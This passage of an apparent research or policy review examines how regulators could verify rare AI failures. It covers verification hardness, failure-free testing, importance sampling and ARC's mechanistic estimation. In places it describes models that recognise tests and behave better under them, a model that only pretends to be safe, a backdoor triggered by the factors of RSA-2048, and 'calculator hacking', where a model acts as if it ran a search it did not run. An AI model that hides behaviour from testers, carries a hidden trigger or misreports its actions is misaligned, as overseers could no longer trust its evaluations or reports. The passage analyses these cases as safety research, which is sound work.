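Suppose a surrogate model has an expected squared error, ε, of one in a million, which would be an excellent result. This rules out an error above 0.01 throughout any group that makes up 1% of inputs. For a group of one in 10,000 the limit is 0.1, and for one in a million it is 1. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, an error of 1 is a complete reversal, so the average guarantees nothing about groups that rare. No calculation from ε alone can give a tighter limit, because an explanation that is perfect except for an error of 1 on one input in a million has exactly that expected squared error.

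The expected squared error can rule out a reversal on any input only if it is smaller than the probability of the least likely input. If each of the 518 variables in the credit study were a yes/no answer and all combinations were equally likely, that probability would be about 10⁻¹⁵⁶.

### Stating a safety claim and establishing it

Some short explanations do cover the worst case. Anyone can understand the sentence "No permitted request makes this assistant give workable instructions for a toxic gas." The limits that Rao derives do not rule it out, since they apply to explanations that reproduce a model's outputs, and this sentence leaves nearly all of those outputs unspecified. It could be true of an assistant of any complexity, but the regulator has no way to find out whether it is true.

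A single request is enough to disprove a false claim about how a model responds to every permitted request, because anyone can send that request and read the reply. Proving a true claim requires accounting for every permitted request. Computer scientists have studied how hard this is for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

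Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, asked whether any input within given limits leads to an output within given limits, such as a forbidden range. They argued that this problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class NP. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, in this case a single bad input. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

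The proof converts a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

for each condition, where the q's are its three parts. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results. If the puzzle has 50 conditions, asking whether the network can ever output 50 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly too.

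The printed proof has gaps. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the component that should force them close to 0 or 1 also accepts 0.5. Requiring max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x) to equal ½ would fix this. According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the argument also needs a bound on how much space the numbers in a bad input take up, because otherwise that input might not be a short proof. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in both halves of the argument and showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with only one layer between input and output and a single output.

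Accepting a rough answer does not make the problem easier in general. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that approximating a network's largest output to within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. A simple method checks every region of the input space in which the network acts as a linear formula. Its running time grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with ℓ layers, at most n units per layer and d inputs. With one hidden layer of 100 units (ℓ = 2), this expression equals 10,000 for two inputs and 10²⁰ for ten. Froese and colleagues showed that no method can be fundamentally faster on all networks, assuming 3-SAT is as hard as researchers generally believe.

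### What hardness implies for a particular network

These results concern methods that must work for every network, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to check. Katz and colleagues tested their own method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Every ReLU is either on or off, so a naive check could involve 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the method eliminated most of them. In under eight hours, it proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set limits on distance and speed. It also found an input on which one network broke a different rule, and it ran out of time on some of the other checks.

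An AI assistant is a much harder case because its network is vastly larger and the harms are harder to define. The properties in the aircraft study were inequalities between numbers, but nobody has a formula for "workable instructions for a toxic gas". The Alignment Research Center says it does not yet know how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophic output but would almost never be triggered by a useful model. Without an adequate definition of the harm, even a flawless proof might establish the wrong property.

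Even full access to a model might not reveal whether it can fail. The Alignment Research Center imagines a system that acts catastrophically whenever its input solves a particular 3-SAT puzzle. An inspector could read every line of its code and still be unable to tell whether such an input exists. In a related example, half the functions in a collection return 0 on all N inputs, and the other half return 1, a failure, on exactly one input. If nobody can tell which kind a given function is, a reasonable estimate of its failure rate is 1/(2N). An inspector can therefore make a sensible estimate of the risk without being able to show that it is zero.

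Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying a finite ReLU network. The theorem states that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This result depends on programs that can run forever. A finite ReLU network always stops and has a finite number of on/off combinations to check, so the procedure in *Reluplex* will eventually reach an answer. Rice's theorem could apply to systems that place a network inside a program with unlimited time and memory. Even then, someone could still prove a property of one such system, because the theorem would only exclude a method that works for all of them.

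### When firm and regulator weight inputs differently

A regulator that worries about rare inputs gives them more weight than the firm does, but in the theory of targeted explanations this difference causes no conflict. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a vendor that trains a medical screening tool on its own sample of patients, while the hospital that uses the tool cares only about the patients it treats. The score that minimises squared error for a given type of patient is the average outcome for that type, 𝔼[y | x], regardless of how common the type is. A vendor with a fully flexible model would therefore choose this score for every type in its data, including one that occurs once in ten million.

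The result holds only if the vendor finds the exact optimum. Correcting an error of 1 on a type of patient that occurs once in ten million reduces the vendor's average squared error by only 10⁻⁷. If training stops when the average is within 0.0001 of the best possible value, errors of 1 could remain on as many as one patient in 10,000. Data are also limited, a problem that Blattner and colleagues explicitly set aside. In their credit study, they trained models on about 240,000 files. A type of borrower that occurs once in ten million would have only a 2.4% chance of appearing in those files at all.

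The firm's data must also cover every input that the regulator cares about. If the vendor's sample contains only adults and the hospital treats children, the vendor has no reason to prefer one way of scoring children over another. The theorem assumes that such cases do not arise, and it proves the firm's choice optimal only for inputs that can occur in the firm's data.

Finally, the model must be able to use all the relevant variables. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people with high blood pressure alone and 50% of those who also have a heart condition, but the tool records only blood pressure. If 5% of the vendor's patients with high blood pressure have the heart condition, the best score for that group is 12%. If half of the hospital's patients with high blood pressure have it, the best score there is 30%, so the hospital needs a different model even though the disease risks with and without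 the heart condition are the same in both places.

The theorem's assumptions are therefore least realistic for rare inputs, where the firm has little data and gains little by improving. A serious failure can persist on such inputs even when nobody wants it. The developer of an AI assistant presumably does not want it to help anyone make a toxic gas, so a regulator that looked only for conflicts between its aims and the developer's would have no particular reason to examine those requests.

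### Smooth models

If a model's output changes only gradually, a serious failure at one input also affects nearby inputs, where a tester might find it. Suppose the correct output is 0 everywhere, each variable runs from 0 to 1, and the model's outputs at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs (a Lipschitz constant of 1). If the model wrongly outputs 1 at some input, its output is at least 0.5 at every input within a distance of 0.5.

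That neighbourhood can cover most of the input space when there are two variables, but it covers almost none of it when there are many. The figures below assume that the failure is at the centre of the space and that all inputs are equally likely.

| Number of variables | Share of inputs within 0.5 of the failure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% |
| 100 | About 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸ % |

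With ten variables, a tester who tried 10,000 random inputs would find about 25 bad ones, but with twenty variables, finding one would take about 40 million tries. Failures near the edge of the input space are harder to hit, because part of the neighbourhood around them lies outside it. If the model's output can change ten times as fast, the share of bad inputs for ten variables falls by a factor of ten billion.

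Smoothness is more useful for ordinary inputs, which often lie near a lower-dimensional surface, than for unusual inputs away from it. For a chatbot, it is unclear what smoothness would mean, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

The regulator would also need to know how smooth the model is, which can be measured by its Lipschitz constant. Froese and colleagues proved that computing this constant for a ReLU network is NP-hard, and that approximating it is also NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. One exception is "input convex" networks, a restricted design whose output can only curve upwards, for which one version of the constant is easy to compute. A firm could choose such a design to make its model checkable, but this would limit what the model can represent.

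### When an average is enough

Not every rare failure matters. A regulator might care about expected harm, the probability of each failure multiplied by the damage it does, and for many products that is reasonable. The limit derived earlier then becomes useful. If the expected squared error is ε, the chance that the explanation is wrong by t or more is at most ε/t². If each such surprise does at most H of damage, the expected damage per use is at most

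Hε/t²

Suppose ε is one in a million and only errors of 1 do any harm. If a wrongly rejected loan application costs the applicant $500, the expected damage is at most $0.0005 per application, or $500 per million applications. A supervisor could well decide that this is too little to investigate further. But if a failure could cause $1 billion in damage, the threshold in California's SB 53, the same accuracy limits expected damage only to $1,000 per request, which would give a regulator almost no reassurance.

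The calculation works best when someone can notice and correct a mistake before it does much damage. For example, a rejected loan applicant can complain, and the lender can reconsider. The calculation also requires an ε that reflects how people actually use the model, including any deliberate searches for dangerous requests.

Expected harm can be misleading when failures happen together. A credit model that misjudges 1% of loans every year has the same average error as one that misjudges every loan in one year out of a hundred and none in the other years. A bank could price the steady losses into its interest rates, but a year in which every loan was misjudged might bankrupt it. A supervisor responsible for banking stability would need to know which kind of model the bank was using.

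At the extreme, some people would reject the trade-off between probability and harm. The Alignment Research Center defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. By this definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. A regulator that accepts this distinction could judge the car by averages, as long as it counted injuries across the whole fleet. For a system capable of catastrophe, it would have to look at the worst case, or at least set a maximum probability of catastrophe far below what could be detected from an average.

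### Choosing an explanation for the worst case

A regulator concerned with the worst case should choose a different targeted explanation. In the theory of Blattner and colleagues, the best list of variables T leaves the smallest average squared disagreement between the firm's preferred model, f_F, and the regulator's, f_R. If the regulator cares about the largest error instead, the quantity to minimise becomes

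min_β sup |f_F(x) − f_R(x) − β·x_T|

taken over all permitted inputs. The rest of the theory still applies, because the firm continues to minimise its own average error and so responds to required coefficients in the same way.

The change can reverse the choice of variable. Suppose the hospital and its vendor disagree by 0.10 about how much high blood pressure should add to a score, and by 0.90 about the heart condition, which 0.01% of patients have. The table shows the disagreement that remains under each explanation, with the coefficients chosen to minimize the figure in each column.

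| Variable in the explanation | Average squared disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.00008 | 0.45 |
| Heart condition | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

Blood pressure ranks above the heart condition by average, and would until about 0.31% of patients had the condition, but the heart condition ranks higher by maximum however rare it is.

The maximum also has a drawback, because it ignores how many people an error affects. In the table, the hospital can reduce the largest disagreement to 0.45 only by shifting every patient's score by 0.45, which makes the score worse for 9,999 patients in 10,000 to improve it for one. A more sensible rule would cap the largest disagreement and minimise the average among the explanations within that cap. With a cap of 0.10, the hospital would choose the heart condition.

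All this assumes that the hospital already suspects the heart condition. If it doesn't, it has to search for the largest disagreement. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed doing so by comparing a new model f with a reference model f₀ that experts consider safe, such as an established credit score. They look for the maximum deviation,

max D(f(x), f₀(x)), over all x in C

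where D measures the gap between the outputs and C contains every input the model might conceivably receive. A patient with a body temperature of 27°C belongs in C even though such patients are extremely rare.

The difficulty of the search depends on the type of model. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups and gives every input in a group the same output, so a computer can compare a tree of 20 groups with one of 30 by checking at most 600 overlaps. An additive model sums a separate effect for each variable. If the reference is a tree, the computer can find the extremes one variable at a time within each of the tree's groups. For boosted trees, the search may yield only upper and lower bounds on the worst deviation. A computer can find the worst deviation of simple models exactly, which gives a regulator a reason to prefer them whether or not an official can read them.

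In one test, Wei and colleagues compared an additive model of people's incomes with a decision tree. The comparison led them to capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the additive model's score dipped for no obvious reason. A fault this narrow has little effect on average accuracy, but the comparison revealed it without anyone having to suspect it in advance.

In a simplified mortgage example, the new model deviated most from the reference tree in favour of approval when applicants' debts were above the tree's threshold. It gave these applicants a much better chance than the tree did because they had requested preapproval. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might agree with the tree in these cases. The tree also gave a varied group of applicants the same 65.2% chance of approval, while the new model distinguished sensibly between them, so a large deviation in that group counted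 in the new model's favour. The researchers conclude that a large deviation is a reason to investigate, not proof of danger.

They leave specialised methods for neural networks to later research. When the regulator can only query a model, a search can find a dangerous deviation, but if it finds none, the regulator still doesn't know whether the model is safe or the search missed an input that triggers one.

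## Estimating how likely a rare failure is

If a tester chooses inputs at random and finds no dangerous reply, the result is still evidence about how often the model fails. A regulator can use that evidence even when nobody can explain the model. Testing is the simplest way to estimate the probability of a rare failure, and it works well unless the failure is too rare.

### What failure-free tests can establish

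Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and a tester sends it n requests drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large enough to push this chance below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so the tester can rule out such values of p with 95% confidence. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

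p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to an AI assistant that receives a billion requests a day.

| Failure-free tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Daily failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

An assistant that only just met a limit of one failure in ten million requests would pass the 30-million-request test, which allows no failures, only 5% of the time, because it would produce three failures on average. It would need a true failure rate of one in a hundred million to have a 74% chance of passing. A test with a single failure is still useful, but the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of requests.

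Thirty million requests are about 43 minutes of this assistant's traffic, so generating the replies is feasible. Checking them is harder. One person checking a reply a minute would need about 250 years of full-time work, so the tester needs an automated judge, and the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, people have to review 3,000 false alarms. If it misses half of the dangerous replies, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the test results would not reveal the missed replies.

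The argument comes from research on aircraft and other systems whose software must almost never fail. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out that testing cannot confirm the failure rates such systems require. A common target was one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because the programs might fail on the same inputs, and showing that they don't would take just as much testing.

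Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the point in terms of prediction in the same year. If a tester starts with no opinion about p, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean tests the chance that the next n uses are also clean is

(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

or about one half. After 30 million clean tests, this tester should give only even odds that the assistant will get through its next 43 minutes of public use without a dangerous reply. Someone with good independent reasons to think the assistant safe could be more confident, but the confidence would come from those reasons and not from the tests.

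### When use differs from testing

The rule of three applies only to requests drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If one request in 100,000 comes from someone trying to get around the assistant's safeguards, and the assistant fails on 1% of those requests and no others, its overall failure rate is one in ten million. If a new trick spreads online and such requests become ten times as common, the failure rate rises to one in a million, even though the model has not changed.

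OpenAI has tried to make testing more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared their forecasts with the models' behaviour in public use.

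When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The real rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the forecasts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how web tools responded. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

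These results are useful for misbehaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies, but the sample is too small for much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be just under 10%, which is consistent with the rule of three.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, and mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones, which is a strong argument for testing on real requests.

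A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, but if its behaviour does change, the tests can become much less informative. If a model recognises 99% of its tests and behaves perfectly on all of those, only the other 1% show how it ordinarily behaves. In that case, 30 million tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 300,000 unrecognised ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in ten million to one in 100,000. The tester would need to know the recognition rate to make this correction, and a model that hid its awareness could make the rate hard to measure.

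### Sampling where failures are more common

A tester can run far fewer tests by concentrating on risky requests and then adjusting for how rare those requests are. If one request in 1,000 concerns chemistry, then 30,000 clean tests on chemistry requests bound the failure rate among them at one in 10,000. Those failures therefore add at most one in ten million to the overall rate, which is the same bound as before with a thousandth of the tests. This bounds the overall rate only if dangerous replies to requests that don't look like chemistry are rare enough to ignore, which these tests don't check.

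Importance sampling takes this idea further. Instead of sampling replies x from the model's own distribution p, the tester samples them from another distribution, q, that produces harmful replies more often. Each harmful reply then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it. With h(x) equal to 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise,

Pr(harm) = 𝔼[h(x) × p(x)/q(x)], with x drawn from q

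For instance, a modified assistant might give a dangerous reply one time in ten, and each such reply might be 100,000 times as likely from the modified assistant as from the original. A thousand samples from the modified assistant would contain about 100 dangerous replies. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so dividing the total by the thousand samples gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million for the original. Sampling the original directly would take about a million replies, on average, to produce one dangerous reply.

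Wu and Hilton created the first benchmark for methods of this kind on language models. They used small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with one, two or four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would pick a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next, given random inputs from one of eight distributions. To find the true probabilities, they ran about four billion inputs from each distribution through each model. The target probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

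Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely. The alternative, activation extrapolation, runs ordinary inputs through the network and splits the internal state for each into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then recombines parts from different inputs. Ten thousand inputs yield 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true. Importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's comparison.

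Its advantage depends partly on how they scored the methods. They first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and so estimated a probability of exactly zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

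Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method, which moves step by step through internal states towards those that produce the token. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It did better than extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates by the same factor counted about equally, but worse when underestimates counted much more. A regulator concerned with toxic gas might reasonably prefer extrapolation, even though it exaggerates the risk. An estimate of zero is the worst error here, because it looks like a finding of safety but may only mean that the search failed.

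### Estimating harmful replies

Researchers have since extended importance sampling from single tokens to whole replies. Angell and colleagues showed that repeated sampling draws harmful replies from models trained for safety, and they developed a less compute-intensive way to measure how often this happens. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction in which the two differ most consistently, and partly removed it while the model was running, which made the model refuse less. Because the estimates become erratic when the altered model differs too much from the original, they blended the two or switched back to the original after the first part of the reply.

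They tested the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. For each request, they compared an estimate based on 1,000 replies from the altered model with the share of harmful replies among 10,000 from the original. Most estimates were close to that share. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

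Some of the estimates are far too low for any direct check to confirm. For a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. One of 25 innocent rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. Sampling 10,000 replies can confirm the higher figure, but is far too few to confirm the lower one. The researchers' comparison excluded requests that drew no harmful reply in 10,000 samples, so the evidence of accuracy covers only chances of about one in 10,000 or higher. The finding that risk depends on wording is well supported, because direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings drew harmful replies much sooner.

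The method can also miss a type of harmful reply that the original model produces if the altered model almost never produces it. A typical run will then contain no example, and the estimate will be too low. In theory the average over many runs is still correct, but only because a very rare run would give an enormous overestimate. The tester also needs the model's internal parameters, so a regulator would have to obtain them or have the developer run the test.

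Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid that requirement. They measured how often models produce runaway replies of at least 20,000 tokens. The procedure starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the longest replies. It then varies those prompts to build a new group of 1,000 whose replies are all at least that long, and repeats the process until enough replies pass the threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, this took three rounds of selection, after which 33.5% of the last group passed. The estimate was therefore

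0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

from 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply.

This works because length comes in degrees, so the procedure can measure which prompts are getting closer. It would be harder to apply to the toxic-gas case, where refusals look much alike. The prompts were also artificial. Each was a string of 40 tokens generated from the vocabulary of either the tested model or a separate small model. The choice of vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, for example, ran past 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of the prompts generated from its own vocabulary and 0.93% of those generated from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a common yardstick for comparing models, not as estimates of what happens in public use.

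### Forecasting from a small test

A tester who can estimate the risk of individual requests can also try to predict the risk of the worst one in a much larger set. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that the largest elicitation probability grows predictably with the number of requests. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the riskiest of 100 requests might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous reply, the riskiest of 1,000 a one-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 would have a one-in-1,000 chance.

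The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues made successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, including forecasts of behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry. To save computing time, they often used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful reply.

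Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their own estimates. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose risk is at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n requests has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one request in 10,000 carries a risk above 1%, a set of 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of including at least one such request. The researchers estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful questions and predicted the worst case in the other 70% well. This test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and the random split probably put rewordings of the same question in both.

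This kind of extrapolation assumes that the worst requests are more extreme versions of those already tested. That seems reasonable for failures that become gradually more likely as a request is reworded. But the extrapolation would miss a model that fails only when a request contains a secret password, because no other request would show a raised risk.

### Explanations written for an algorithm

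The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate such risks from a network's internal structure. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a network is meant for an algorithm rather than a person. It may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as the algorithm can use it to calculate how often the network will fail.

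ARC illustrates the benefit with a catastrophe that occurs only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to see one case. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million inputs each, or three million in total.

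With those totals, we would expect to see each event only once, which is not enough for a reliable estimate. With a million inputs per condition, there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never appears, which would make the estimate zero. A hundred million inputs per condition, still far fewer than 10¹⁸, would give an estimate with a standard error of about 17%. The assumption that the conditions are independent is a much greater concern. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. At a billion requests a day, that would mean about a thousand catastrophes a day rather than the estimated one every billion days.

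ARC's general conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", concerns estimators that are "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator predicts a network's behaviour from its structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose structural reasoning predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 inputs as 1 and keep predicting 0 for the rest until it incorporated an explanation of why the network kept outputting 1.

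The first version of the principle was that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as random sampling in about the same computing time. ARC noticed that this is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could contain just the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it without analyzing how the network works.

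The repair is to ask many questions that the explanation cannot answer in advance. ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and requires the estimator G to be accurate on average over random contexts:

𝔼_c[(G(c) − 𝔼_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ 𝔼_c[Var_x(M(c, x))] / N

Here M is the quantity of interest, such as 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of samples that would take the same computing time. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from N random samples. With a context of 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, too many for an explanation to list the answers, so it has to describe structure that helps with all of them.

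For rare events, however, matching sampling by this measure is easy. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that guessing zero has a tiny squared error. If the true probability is one in ten million, the expected squared error from a million samples is 10⁻¹³, while a guess of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁴. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

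An explanation is also useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which another algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains and takes about as long as the training. That might double the cost of producing a model.

### Results and doubts

In 2026 ARC estimated the average output of one class of networks more efficiently than random sampling does. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer feeds the next, with randomly chosen weights. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), describes a method that never runs the network. It starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates approximate statistics for each layer in turn, such as averages, variances and more complicated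 correlations.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. With the computing budget of N random samples, they sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%, whereas the samples themselves would usually have included no such event.

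The method depends on the network's weights being random, though, and a network with random weights has learned nothing. Training creates complicated correlations that the current method would ignore. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. The method is therefore still at the research stage for an assistant like the one above, and a regulator could not yet order it as a test.

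A former ARC researcher who now works at the EU's AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that it ever will be. The researcher's essay *Low Probability Estimation*, published before the 2026 results, asks how likely ChatGPT is to end a reply of at least 100 words with a death threat if the prompt is ten random words from a dictionary. So many unlikely routes lead to that ending that the author sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds.

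The essay's other main objection is that the chance of a failure depends on how real users write, which no analysis of the network alone can determine. Suppose a model fails only when a request has three unusual properties, each of which appears in 2 of every 10,000 requests. The chance of a failure is 8 in a trillion if the properties are independent, but 2 in 10,000 if they always appear together.

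According to the former researcher, ARC usually replies that the estimate doesn't need to be exact, only to reflect what the model itself "knows" about the probabilities. After a year at ARC, the researcher still could not explain what this meant. ARC's written work argues more clearly that even a rough estimate could distinguish a model that is only pretending to be safe from one that is safe, because the first should behave catastrophically far more often. The ARC overview proposes learning about real users' requests from samples and reserving structural analysis for the model, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped the requests in that way. This seems right for ordinary requests but less so for hostile ones, which users choose to defeat the safeguards.

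A harder case for ARC is a model that misbehaves only after a signal no tester can produce. The standard example is a model that behaves well until someone shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can easily check whether the factors are correct. They have a negligible chance of appearing in any set of requests a tester can construct today, so even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would be falsely reassuring. The former researcher reports that ARC acknowledges this problem and has no solution.

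ARC's executive director, in *Returning to ARC*, estimates a chance of about 10% that the group will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The main uncertainty is whether finding an explanation of a network is much harder than training it. The director still considers the work worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk from advanced AI, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within a year.

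### What a regulator needs beside the number

A failure rate of "one in ten million" could come from running 30 million random tests, taking a few hundred samples from an altered model, or multiplying three other rates. These methods deserve different amounts of trust, so a regulator needs to know which one the developer used.

The developer should first describe the input distribution by stating which users, languages, products and dates the requests came from, and what it left out. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT traffic, for example, excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The developer should estimate the failure rate on hostile requests separately, so that the regulator can work out how the overall rate would change if they became more common. In the earlier example, the developer would report a 1% failure rate on attempts to get around the safeguards and a current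 frequency of one attempt in 100,000 requests. The regulator could then replace that frequency with its own guess.

Assumptions matter most when the estimate is very small. Return to the three conditions that together gave 10⁻¹⁸, and suppose there is a 1% chance that they are not independent but always occur together. The overall probability of catastrophe is then at least

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸

which is ten billion times the original estimate and means ten catastrophes a day at a billion requests. Making the calculation more precise would not change this, but evidence about independence would. The developer should therefore list each assumption, say what supports it and recalculate the estimate without it. The list should cover the automated judge, with the share of planted harmful replies that it missed, and whether the model could recognise the tests.

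The statement of uncertainty should include a range and the lowest probability at which anyone has checked the method against direct counts. For Angell and colleagues' method, that is about one in 10,000, so any lower estimate is an extrapolation. A regulator should also ask whether the developer used the estimate during training. A model trained to lower its estimated failure rate may have become safer, or it may have learned to fail in ways the estimate doesn't capture. A second estimation method, not used in training, could help show which happened.

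Some estimates can be checked after release. If the assistant's true rate is one in ten million, a day of public use will produce about 100 dangerous replies among a billion, enough to measure the rate to within about 20% if someone can find them. That would be a good way to hold a developer to its forecast for correctable errors. It would not be acceptable for a failure that could kill many people, because even the first occurrence would be the disaster that the estimate was supposed to prevent.

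## Whether people given explanations find a model's faults

To estimate a failure rate, a tester must already know which failure to count, so someone also has to find the faults that nobody has listed. Researchers have tested whether people who understand a model notice what is wrong with it. They have studied members of the public who read simple formulas, and investigators who examined language models containing deliberately planted faults.

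### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

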